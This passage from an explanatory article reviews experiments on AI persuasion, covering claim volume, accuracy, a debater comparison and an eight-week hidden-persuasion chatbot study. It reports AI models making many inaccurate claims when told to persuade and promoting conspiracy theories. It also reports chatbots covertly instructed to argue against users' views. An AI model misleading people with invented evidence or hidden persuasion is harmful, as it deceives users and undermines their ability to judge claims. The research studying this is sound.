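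As in the headline experiment, people who claimed more expertise were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but Jones and colleagues measured resistance to true and false arguments together. Participants earned nothing for right answers, so they might have resisted more if mistakes had had consequences.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

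If facts persuade people, a developer who wants a persuasive model will make it produce more facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told them to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to people's moral values shifted opinions less than either instruction.

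The more persuasive models and instructions often produced less accurate claims. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. But among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

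The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced an average of 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average across all combinations was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combinations, compared with 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate for the average.

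Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up information, and it did not become more persuasive. This fits the view that falsehoods alone don't increase persuasion, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, including professional fundraisers and four world champion debaters. Elite debaters shifted political opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also persuaded people to give an average of about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the fundraisers did.

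Much of this advantage seems to come from how many claims the AI makes. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

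People also could not tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

Researchers who think facts favour the truth can reply that readers do not need to detect lies if the AI system tells none. The accuracy rule supports this view, as does the small group in the 2024 experiments who believed in real conspiracies and did not significantly change their minds. Those who doubt that readers can protect themselves can answer that readers would then depend on whoever controls the system. A dishonest operator will not add an accuracy rule, and an honest one may still use a system that misleads by presenting facts selectively.

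These positions are compatible because evidence persuades people, but so does invented evidence that they cannot check. As in the earlier example of the mechanic and the chatbot, a convincing case is a sign of truth only if the system makes convincing cases less often for false claims than for true ones. An accuracy rule can create that difference, but people will be misled if they put the same trust in a system that invents its evidence.

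The results rule out the more extreme versions of both views. GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as effectively as it refuted them, so people cannot generally recognise invented evidence. But accuracy did make a difference, since the accuracy rule weakened the two sides unequally, and people who were sure of a right answer were harder to move than people who were sure of a wrong one.

### Persuasion in everyday use

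In all these experiments, people had agreed to have a conversation or to judge claims with AI feedback. Hidden persuasion in ordinary use may be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 Americans used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some people's chatbots received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

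Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, the equivalent of about 1 percentage point in a vote. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the hidden effect.

One reason was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. But even people who had at least one persuasive conversation moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The remarks were short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, so they could not contain much evidence. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

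Universal basic income is a policy, so this experiment does not directly measure how well a chatbot could spread a false belief. But a lack of openings would limit hidden corrections as much as hidden lies. It would matter much less if a person asked a chatbot about a conspiracy theory, because he would be starting the kind of conversation that has large effects.

Even those effects can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A person who returns to the same chatbot every week might keep a false belief for longer, but the experiments did not test this.
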